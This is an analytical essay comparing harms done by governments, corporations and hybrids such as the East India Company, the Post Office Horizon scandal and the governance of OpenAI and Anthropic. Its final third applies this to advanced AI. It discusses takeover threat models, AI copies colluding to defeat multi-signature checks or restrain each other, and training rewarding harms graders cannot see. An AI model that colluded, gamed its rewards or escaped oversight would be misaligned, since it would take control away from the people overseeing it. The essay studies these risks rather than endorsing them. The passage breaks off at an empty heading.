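The cautious estimate of deaths from mass killing and the usual estimate for tobacco are both about 100 million, but the match is a coincidence, and the two kinds of death are very different. The victims of mass killing had no choice, whereas many smokers enjoyed smoking, and some would have carried on whatever the companies had told them. But many smokers started as teenagers, and the companies lied to them about the risk and about how hard it would be to stop, so they consented to much less than it appears.

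The victims also lost different amounts of life. Asma and colleagues put the average loss for smokers at 14 years. If that applied to each of the 100 million, they lost 1.4 billion years of life in total. If the people whom governments murdered would otherwise have lived another 30 years on average, they lost about 3 billion. This calculation leaves out the terror of those murdered and the years smokers spent ill.

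The totals also cover different things. The tobacco total covers a single industry and excludes deaths from other products that companies have sold, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. The other total covers mass killings around the world but excludes soldiers who died in battle. Responsibility is also harder to assign for tobacco. If the companies had told the truth in 1954, they would have prevented some of the later deaths, but nobody knows what fraction.

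Any ranking of governments and corporations by harm depends on a guess about the likelihood of nuclear war. If a war that would kill 5 billion people had about a 1 in 600 chance of happening each year, its average annual toll would match tobacco's present 8 million deaths. Many people would fear the war more even at much lower odds, because a society can recover from losing 8 million people a year but might not recover from losing most of its population at once.

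### Are governments the greater danger?

The case against governments, a version of which appeared in the 2022 reply to Katja Grace, can be set out in steps:

1. The worst harms require power over people who would otherwise resist or escape.
2. Governments have far more of this power than companies.
3. Governments can keep paying for a harm that brings in no money.
4. A state can stop a company, but no higher authority can reliably stop a state.
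5. Governments are therefore capable of worse harm than companies, and the record of mass killing confirms it.

Whether the worst harms require force depends on what "worst" means. Mass murder nearly always requires force, but tobacco has killed a similar number of people without it. Governments have more force than corporations almost everywhere, though less clearly in a country like Sudan, where rival armies fight over the state.

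A harmful activity that pays for itself doesn't need a state treasury to fund it, and may last longer as a result. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, while companies have been selling cigarettes for well over a century. States differ in how well their own institutions can stop them, and the evidence on regime type, though mixed, gives some support to the view that limits on the executive save lives.

So the argument is right about deliberate killing and about the worst that could happen, but wrong about which institution is more likely to shorten someone's life in a peaceful democracy, where cigarettes are a much greater danger than the police.

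One objection is that governments also prevent enormous harm. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and governments working through the World Health Organization eradicated it by 1980. In 2014, Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated that tobacco control, much of it the work of governments, had prevented about 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964. These achievements matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to have a government. (Companies would deserve similar credit for the vaccines and medicines they make.)

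Institutions can often use the same powers to help or to harm, so the good they do doesn't reduce the worst harm they could do. The Netherlands kept thorough population registers, which recorded people's religion, for ordinary administrative reasons. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews.

The other objection is that companies might behave like the worst governments if nothing stopped them. States don't let companies keep nuclear weapons or private armies, so we can infer little about what companies would do with them from the fact that modern companies have never used them. An economic model by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, which Anderton and Brauer describe, makes this worry more precise. In the model, two groups share what a country produces, and the winner of a war between them can kill members of the losing group. The winner then loses their labour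 but has to share less. Mass killing therefore becomes more attractive when wealth comes from natural resources rather than labour.

The groups in this model want as much as they can get and act without hatred, much like a company that maximises profit. A mining company that ruled a territory by force would face much the same calculation about people who lived on top of the ore. Its need for profit would discourage killing that brought in nothing, but it would protect the miners more than the villagers. Trading companies with armies have ruled large territories, and their conduct is better evidence on this point than that of companies subject to a state's laws and police.

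## Mixed forms: chartered companies, state-owned firms and public benefit corporations

The English East India Company closely resembled that imaginary mining company. It had shareholders in London and an army in India, and it taxed millions of people who had no say in its decisions.

Ordinary companies and governments differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most by comparing them. Mixed forms, such as a company with an army or a state body funded by its sales, can help separate the effects of these differences.

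### The East India Company in Bengal

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it was mainly a trader. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and an alliance that included the Mughal emperor in 1764. In 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

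The taxes changed how the company made money. A trader who wants cloth has to offer weavers a price they will accept, and the company had shipped silver from England to pay them. After 1765 it could tax Bengal's farmers and buy cloth with their money. It still had to please its customers in London, but it depended much less on the consent of anyone in Bengal.

The rains failed in 1769, and a famine followed. The colonial official William Hunter, who studied the records a century later, wrote that the company gave up less than 5 per cent of the land tax in the worst year and added 10 per cent for the next. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that net tax collections in 1771 had exceeded those of 1768 because officials had "violently kept up" the revenue. He thought at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Later writers turned that share into a toll of 10 million,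 but the historian Rajat Datta puts the toll at about 1.2 million.

A ruler who wanted to maximize profit should have been more generous than this. Suppose a farming family pays 10 a year in tax and would cost 20 to feed through a drought. A company that expects to collect the tax for many years gains by feeding the family.

But the company's shareholders and staff weren't thinking that far ahead. Within a few years of the tax grant, the dividend rose from 6 to 12.5 per cent. Officials in Bengal hoped to make a fortune and sail home, and some traded in rice during the famine. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that once such an official had left with his money, an earthquake could swallow the whole country without affecting his interests. The directors condemned the rice dealing, but their letters took about six months to arrive.

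The company at least needed farmers to tax, but the Dutch East India Company had less use for the people of the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. After the islanders sold nutmeg to its rivals, the Dutch company conquered the islands in 1621 and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the about 15,000 inhabitants. It then brought in enslaved workers to tend the trees. This fits Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's model, in which killing becomes more attractive when wealth comes from natural resources.

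Parliament had power over the English company's charter, but many MPs owned shares in the company, and from 1767 it paid the Treasury £400,000 a year. Parliament took firm control only after the company ran short of cash in 1772 and asked for a rescue. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million, restricted its dividends, and created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta. In 1784 it added a government board to supervise the company's rule.

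In 1858, after a huge rebellion, the British government took over the East India Company's territories. Removing the shareholders didn't end the famines. More than 5 million people died in the famine of 1876 to 1878, and between 2 and 3 million in Bengal in 1943. Officials could prevent such deaths when they chose to. In 1874 they imported enough rice into Bihar that hardly anyone starved, but critics attacked the cost, and Richard Temple, who had run the relief effort, spent far less freely in the next famine.

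The desire for quick profit probably made the famine of 1770 worse, but it can't fully explain it. Under both the company and the British government, subjects could not vote out the people who taxed them. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine.

### China's tobacco monopoly

China's cigarette monopoly has no private shareholders, but it has a strong reason to sell. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates the industry, and the China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly all of the country's cigarettes. In practice, the two are one organisation with the same head. In 2023 it brought the state about 1.5 trillion yuan (some $210 billion) in taxes and profits, equal to about 7 per cent of the government's general budget revenue.

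China's state tobacco monopoly helps to write the rules for its industry, where a private cigarette company would have to lobby the people who write them. In 2005 China ratified the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Yet the monopoly belonged to the group of ministries that carried out the treaty, and it took charge of the warnings on packets. China chose written warnings, while more than 100 countries require pictures.

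In 2009 the government raised cigarette taxes, but the monopoly absorbed the increase and shop prices barely moved. In 2015 the government raised them again and had the monopoly pass the increase on. Prices rose by about 10 per cent, and sales fell by about 8 per cent over two years. A government that owns the seller can therefore cut smoking quickly if it wants to. But the 2015 increase also raised tax revenue, so the state did not have to choose between health and money.

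State ownership doesn't have to lead to weak rules. Thailand has a state cigarette maker too, but its health ministry leads tobacco control. Thailand introduced picture warnings in 2005 and later became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging. Foreign companies hold a large share of the Thai market, so strict rules also cost the Thai state less than they would cost China's. Still, the comparison suggests that it matters a great deal whether the seller also regulates the product.

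### The Post Office and Horizon

The British government owns all of Post Office Limited, which runs most of its branches through independent business people called sub-postmasters. The company is a "public corporation", a state-controlled body that manages its own daily affairs and covers more than half of its production costs through sales.

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. If a branch took in £5,000 one day but a software error made Horizon record £7,000, the branch would appear to be missing £2,000. The Post Office would then hold the sub-postmaster liable for the money, and might also end her contract or prosecute her.

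The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and acquitted another 50 to 60. Many defendants faced charges of both theft and false accounting. A theft conviction would probably mean prison, but someone who admitted false accounting could hope for a suspended or community sentence. Even an innocent person therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty. Afterwards the Post Office often went to court again to recover the missing money, and some of the people it pursued went bankrupt.

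Families of 13 people who killed themselves blame Horizon. Williams could not definitely establish that Horizon caused these deaths, but he considers it a real possibility. At least 59 others told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide.

The Post Office's investigators had reasons to pursue the money, and they would have recovered none by concluding that the software was wrong. One investigator told the inquiry that all Post Office investigations had recovery targets, according to The Independent's *Recovery targets hiked to unfair level for Post Office investigators, probe told*. The Independent also reported that a former member of the security team described "bonus objectives" for investigators.

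Senior managers say they knew little. Alan Cook, managing director from 2006 to 2010, said he didn't learn until 2009 that the Post Office brought the prosecutions, according to Post Office Limited's *Closing Submissions*. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that the Post Office "knew that there were serious issues" with Horizon. As Post Office Limited explains it, a prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence falls on the organisation, so the court counted everything that anyone there knew. The company asked the inquiry not to blame individuals on the same basis. That seems fair to a manager who had no reason to ask, but a managing director should know that his company brings prosecutions that send people to prison.

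### Why the government did not stop the Post Office

In its closing statement to the inquiry, the Department for Business and Trade (2024) admitted that the government had failed to prevent the harm. Ministers set the Post Office's strategy and subsidies and left daily business to its board. The department still thinks this is the best arrangement, because about 100 ministers have to oversee 423 public bodies, few ministers know how to run a business, and they could be tempted to make decisions for party advantage.

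The department had the power to dismiss directors but few milder ways to intervene. Its officials made the problem worse by treating the line between strategy and operations as "inflexible dogma" when they advised ministers. They should not have seen hundreds of prosecutions of people with similar complaints as merely an operational matter, even if a single prosecution looks like one.

Public ownership didn't make the Post Office see itself as a public servant in court either. When 555 people sued it, the judge wrote that it seemed at times to act as though "answerable only to itself". Sir Martin Donnelly, formerly the department's top civil servant, was surprised that some people at the Post Office had regarded the case as ordinary commercial litigation. Post Office Limited replied that it was, and that no legal principle held the company to a higher standard than any other. It added that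 a duty to act solely in the public interest could conflict with its directors' legal duty to promote the company's success.

Any company in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution, as the Post Office did in the Horizon cases. In 2024 a judge ruled that train companies, some private and some state-run, had wrongly used a fast-track procedure to prosecute tens of thousands of passengers. The Post Office's power to prosecute does not by itself explain the Horizon convictions, because independent public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland, relying on the same data, and courts there also convicted innocent people. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence against it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence in these cases.

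State ownership has helped the Post Office Horizon victims, because a private company with the same liabilities might have gone bankrupt and left them with little. By 31 July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received a total of about £1,666 million (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). But taxpayers provide most of this money, so the payments do little to punish the people responsible.

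Williams has not yet published his findings on who knew what. In July he said that the five remaining volumes were some months away (Williams 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, created the form in 2013. Its law requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

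The law doesn't give the three any weights. Suppose the bottling company's charter commits it to protecting rivers, and a $1 million filter would prevent $3 million of damage to one. The directors could legally buy the filter or refuse to, as long as they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't decide something that nobody "of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. Tirole found the same problem in the mandates of government agencies, but a company also has shareholders pressing for one of the goals.

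People who live by the river can't sue the company for failing to balance their interests with those of its shareholders. Only shareholders can sue, and those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. Two per cent of a company worth $500 billion would be $10 billion, so going public would make it much easier for its shareholders to bring a case.

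Critics call the law weak for other reasons too. The company has to report on its public benefit only to its shareholders and only once every two years, and it doesn't have to use an outside standard. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough to drop the public purpose, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

The law's defenders can say that it mainly protects directors who want to do something for the public at the shareholders' expense, and that it was never meant to let the public run companies. Newmark and Buckmaster lost to eBay partly because they had openly put craigslist's culture ahead of its value to stockholders. In a public benefit corporation with a suitable charter, they could have defended that aim in court, though perhaps not their attempt to punish eBay. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, welcomed the new form in 2014 but stressed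 that shareholders still held the power. The law therefore works best when the people who control the votes believe in the company's public purpose.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

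In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had been formally free to ignore investors and employees, but they could not run the company without them.

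In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft had about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the rest.

The new structure removed the cap on investors' returns. If an early investor's $10 million had grown a thousandfold, the old terms would have given the investor $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $9 billion. Under the new terms, the investor would keep the full $10 billion, and the nonprofit would gain only from the growth in its own shares. Critics saw this as taking money from a charity. OpenAI argued that it needed ordinary shares to raise enough capital. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time.

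The strongest safeguards came from charity law rather than the law on public benefit corporations. Because OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan, and they negotiated conditions before letting it go ahead. When directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model. These conditions come much closer to a constraint than a duty to balance does. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so the foundation's independence depended on those directors overseeing themselves.

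### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had left OpenAI, set it up as a public benefit corporation in 2021. Its directors must weigh what shareholders want against a public purpose, developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls this status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation and suggests it may lead some investors to pay less for the shares. But OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation too, so the more important differences are in who controls the votes.

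Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, with most of the power in two single shares that pay their holders nothing.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and this power has no expiry date. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial stake in the company. Four of the five seats are filled. The trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist.

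A company owned by seven co-founders holds the other share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the seven don't include Ben Mann, although Anthropic still calls him a cofounder. If the seven can't reach a majority on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the co-founders in the group.

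The founders' votes are far larger than their financial stake. Each founder owns about 240 million shares. Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, to its Public Benefit Fund, which implies that the seven founders together own about 10 per cent. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave the founders with about 2 per cent of the company and still a majority of the general vote. Most of the shares owned by Amazon and Google have no votes.

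People who buy the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, gives the main argument on each side: the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but it concentrates authority over AI in a small group. Founders who have promised away most of their shares also have less to gain personally from a higher share price, but neither shareholders nor citizens can remove them if their judgment proves bad.

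Investors have often done well under such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several classes of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors may accept weak voting rights only from companies they already expect to do well, and the share price doesn't measure harm to outsiders.

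The trust looks like the stronger check, since a majority of the board can dismiss a chief executive. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, staff and investors defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff would apparently have a formal way to win a similar fight. Mowshowitz also regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees became known for work on AI safety, though trustees can take expert advice, and experience standing up to powerful people may be just as useful.

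These arrangements protect Anthropic from its shareholders but not from its competitors. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, which should give its leaders some freedom to turn down profitable work. But it had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, and it needs a great deal of revenue to pay for that. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The founders are in a similar position to a tannery owner who would rather not pollute but is competing with one who does.

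Anthropic has given up money for its principles at least once, when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The refusal is some evidence that profit isn't its only objective. The charter, the trust and the founders' own views all favoured refusing, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A better test would be a case in which the founders wanted to release a profitable model and the trust's directors thought it too dangerous.

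### The cases side by side

The table compares the mixed institutions. It includes British India after 1858 because the government there kept most of the East India Company's powers without its shareholders.

| Institution | Objective | Force | Budget | Overseer | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company in Bengal | Dividends, and fortunes for its staff | Its own army | Taxes and trade, with a rescue in 1773 | A distant Parliament that shared the proceeds | Profit doesn't restrain a company that can tax people by force |
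| British India after 1858 | Order, revenue and British interests | Army and police | Taxes | Parliament, but not the people of India | Removing shareholders doesn't protect people who can't remove their rulers |
| China's tobacco monopoly | Revenue for the state | Legal monopoly, which the state enforces | Cigarette sales | The government that takes the money | A public owner can want sales as much as a private one does |
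| Post Office Limited | Commercial success and a public service | Prosecution through the courts | Sales and subsidy | Ministers at arm's length | Public ownership is a weak check if the owner doesn't look |
| OpenAI after 2025 | Profit and a public mission | None | Investors and customers | A foundation, and two attorneys general | A rule that excludes profit from safety decisions is firmer than a duty to balance |
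| Anthropic after its filing | Profit and a public mission | None | Investors and customers | A trust, and founders with most of the other votes | Freedom from shareholders leaves the pressure from rivals in place |

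## What the comparison says about advanced AI

AI systems built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may come to do much of the work that companies and governments do now. People who fear such systems often describe them as powerful agents with the wrong goals. Some governments and corporations are already powerful agents whose goals differ from most people's, so their record might be evidence about how dangerous AI will be.

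### An argument that seems to prove too much

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control of its future ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to pursue goals, partly because systems that pursue goals are useful.
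2. Those goals will probably be terrible for humans. Nobody knows how to specify a good goal fully or how to make a system adopt it, and a system with almost any goal has a reason to gain control of resources that people need.
3. Such systems would be able to take control from humans, either quickly, by inventing powerful technology, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to write a charter that covers everything people care about, and a corporation that maximised revenue might serve its owners well for a while before it had enough influence to harm everyone else. Corporations can also do things that no individual can, and they accumulate power. The argument therefore seems to imply that corporations will ruin the future. They cause serious problems, but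 few people expect them to end humanity.

This shows that the argument is missing something, not that AI is safe. If someone argued that a new drug must be poisonous because it is a white powder, the example of flour would refute the argument, but the drug might still be poisonous.

Grace expects defenders of the argument to say that corporations are made of humans who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. In that case, she replies, the argument has to mention these things and show that AI is different. (She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.)

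A perfectly coherent maximiser always takes whatever action best serves its goal, so it has a reason to seize anything that might help. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards a goal less thoroughly. She imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who forecasts sales and plans strategy but doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains. Real companies behave this way too. The furniture maker uses thinner boards when timber prices rise, but it doesn't consider conquering a country for its forests. If AI systems turn out to be similar, the first step of the argument could be true without giving much support to the second.

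### Governments as the test case

A critic replied in 2022 that Grace had chosen the wrong institutions. The most powerful AI systems will probably pose the largest risks, so people should compare them with the most powerful human organisations. The American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any corporation. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, which resembles the quick route to disaster, though a nuclear war would be less severe. Some governments have also seized great power and ruined many lives, which resembles the slow route.

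The critic concluded only that the record of governments could point either way, and didn't claim that this rescues the argument for AI risk. No government has ever ruled everybody or lasted for ever, and the critic thought it plausible, but not probable, that new technology would change that. In a later exchange, the critic imagined another Earth where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family. If its people asked whether large organisations were dangerous, it would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations.

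The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety for governments than for corporations. There have been millions of corporations, and none has come close to wiping out humanity. But only a few governments have had large nuclear arsenals, and only for a few decades. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 in 600 each year, the world would still have had an 88 per cent chance of avoiding one for 75 years. Corporations have also operated under the supervision of states, which AI systems might escape.

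### What AI systems could do that institutions can't

Other critics of Grace think corporations are safe because they have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A corporation employs a small share of the world's people, who only partly share its goals and find it hard to coordinate. They expect AI developers, by contrast, to keep building more capable systems, because people want things nobody can yet achieve, such as preventing all diseases. Competition also makes goals harder to reach. A political party might win one election with an AI system that places advertisements well, but it will need a better one once its opponents have one too. These critics conclude that developers will eventually build a system that could overpower humanity, even if the first superhuman systems can't.

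In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why hiring more people only helps with some tasks. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky lists several ways in which an AI system could escape such limits:

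- It could think much faster than people. At 50 times human speed, it would get nearly a year's thinking done each week.
- It could run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, whereas a company has to hire people with aims of their own and explain the work to them.
- It could improve the basic methods by which it thinks. A company can't redesign its employees' brains, and its attempts to improve itself often just create more bureaucracy.
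- It need not contain anybody who would object. Even tobacco companies consist of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips, which is what happens to humanity in a well-known thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Rivals, governments and public opinion also limit what companies can do, and managers can be personally punished. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit, but the people who arranged it would risk prison. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system with a large enough lead could ignore such pressures.

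Grace and Yudkowsky disagree less than they appear to. She asks what makes AI more dangerous than corporations, and he offers answers, some more certain than others. Developers can already run many copies of a model, and models write faster than people. It is less clear whether the copies would cooperate perfectly towards a goal of their own, or whether one system could get so far ahead of the others that it would no longer need to bargain with anyone.

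Sceptics add that humanity's defences will improve too. Spain began its conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably have done the same. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because other people also have modern weapons and plotters find it hard to trust each other. People might similarly use some AI systems to restrain others. This could fail if the AI systems colluded, which copies of the same model might do more easily than soldiers.

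### States and corporations as artificial agents

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that states and corporations are superhuman machines that people have been building since the seventeenth century. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an automaton in 1651. Modern states and corporations work in much the same way wherever people set them up, which Runciman thinks helps explain why countries as different as Denmark and South Korea are both rich. He calls the resulting growth in wealth and life expectancy the First Singularity, after futurists' name for the transformation they expect AI to bring.

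Runciman doesn't find this history entirely reassuring, since states and corporations could still kill everyone. He thinks they work well only when they balance each other. Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, an excerpt from an article about the book, compares the state to a general AI with many functions and the corporation to a narrow AI with one purpose. Governments go wrong by becoming exploitative and corrupt, and corporations go wrong when the people making the money also make the rules. Runciman calls the space between these dangers a "narrow corridor", a term he borrows from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

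Lewis and Runciman (2023), in *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, discuss two things states have that even the most powerful companies lack, an army and a currency. Runciman says the US Treasury stopped Facebook's plan for a currency called Libra. Hobbes, by contrast, worried that corporations threatened the state. *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023) quotes his description of them as "worms in the entrails" of the state.

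According to Smith's review, *Cyborgs Old & New*, the lesson of Runciman's book is that states and corporations are also the best means of restraining AI. Runciman considers a darker possibility too, in which they cooperate with AI systems and leave humans out.

Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and ignores the millions of people who died under colonial rule. The second complaint matters for the idea that powerful agents can keep each other in balance. Parliament could restrain the East India Company, but for years it took a share of the Company's money instead, and neither was accountable to the people of Bengal. Two powerful agents can limit each other without protecting anyone else, so AI systems that kept each other in check might leave humans no better off.

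### Which institution does an AI system resemble?

What the comparison shows about advanced AI depends on the system and the feature being compared. Three useful examples are a system that sets an airline's fares, a general-purpose assistant such as Claude, and a system that decides claims for welfare benefits.

The fare-setting system has a company's objective in an unusually pure form, because it pursues revenue and has no founder who cares more about the product. The assistant's objective is more like a public agency's mandate, because its developers want it to be helpful, honest and safe but haven't fixed how much of one to give up for another. A benefits system may have either kind of objective, depending on whether officials tell it to save money or to pay people what the law allows.

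Governments and corporations are poor guides to where an AI system's goals come from. Officials can at least read the law that created their agency. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an AI system's goals, by contrast, emerge from its training, its developer's instructions, its user's requests and its stored memories, a process nobody fully controls or observes.

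During training, developers can reward results more strongly than almost any employer can, because grading an answer can change the AI system itself, whereas a bonus changes what a teacher earns. If the graders can't see some kind of harm, training may favour it, just as Colombia's rewards for dead guerrillas favoured murder. But developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so a released assistant keeps the habits it formed in training but is no longer rewarded for results, a little like an official who has moved from generous bonuses to a fixed salary.

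Grace doubts that customers will want systems that pursue goals as hard as possible. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules over those who look for unforeseen ways to help the company. She adds that buyers may still choose systems that are more single-minded than is good for society, because other people bear some of the side effects.

She also thinks many AI systems may care only about the near future, and so have little reason to take over the world, since most of the benefits would come too late to matter to them. That would make takeover less likely, but it wouldn't rule out smaller disasters. The East India Company's officials in Bengal did great harm partly because they didn't plan far ahead.

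Internal dissent works differently when the staff are copies of one model. In the earlier example, five officials each had an independent four-in-five chance of refusing an order. If five copies of a model instead always made the same choice, with the same chance of refusing, there would be a one-in-five chance that all of them would obey.

| | Five people | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an order goes through if all five must sign | 0.03% | 20% |
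| Chance that it goes through if one signature is enough | 67% | 20% |

When officials are copies of one AI model, a rule that requires many signatures is much less useful, because the copies tend to make the same decision. But it is also harder for a leader to find one official who will do what the others won't, at least until he retrains the model or buys another.

An AI assistant, like an agency with several masters, answers to its developer, the business that uses it, the customer and perhaps a regulator. Unlike an employee's manager, these overseers can run the same test on it a thousand times, erase its memory or switch it off. But Grace thinks AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value. And if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no overseer can recall every copy the way a court can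 dissolve a company.

An AI system has whatever force people connect it to. The fare-setting system has none, while the benefits system can use the state's power to collect debts, as Robodebt did. Armies have a particular reason to connect AI to weapons. Lewis and Runciman discuss nuclear deterrence as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to believe it won't swerve. Runciman argues that a state can make its threat more believable by showing that fewer humans are involved, since a machine has no qualms. That would remove people like Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who reportedly refused to fire a nuclear torpedo.

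### When institutions no longer need people

Companies and governments need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this need may do more than elections or boycotts to make institutions serve people. AI could remove this need even if no system rebels or suddenly becomes much more capable.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of income for over a century. People can buy things mainly because they can earn money by doing useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people will earn less and have less influence over what companies produce. A company that insists on close human supervision of its AI may lose customers to one that doesn't, as a tannery may if its owner chooses not to pollute. Companies and students may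 also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the shift from human work to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or government payments, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy appears rich.

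Governments have had practical reasons to educate their citizens and give them rights, because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from ordinary people. If half of them refuse to pay, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies provide 90 per cent and ordinary people only 10, the same protest costs it 5 per cent. The government might also have AI police who predict the protest and prevent it.

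Evidence links oil and diamonds to mass killing. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's model suggests that advanced AI could create a similar risk, since it could leave a government with little need for almost anyone's labour.

Votes can evidently protect people whose work the state doesn't need. Many democracies treat retired people generously, even though they do little paid work, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But retired people have children who work, and the officials who count the votes and the soldiers who respect the result are also human, so nobody has seen how well elections protect people when a government needs none of them.

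Institutions might normally correct each other. For example, a government might tax AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. They propose some ways to slow this process, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, replies that such scenarios leave out conflict and treat technology as if it developed by itself. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, although people who feel threatened organise, strike and vote. Expectations can also matter as much as events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval that people cause because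 they expect advanced AI to arrive.

Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice and resist, so they and Jedlička disagree mainly about whether resistance would work. His argument is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but not a reason to think the future is safe. A government facing mass unrest might rush to replace its police with machines that won't side with the crowd.

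### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

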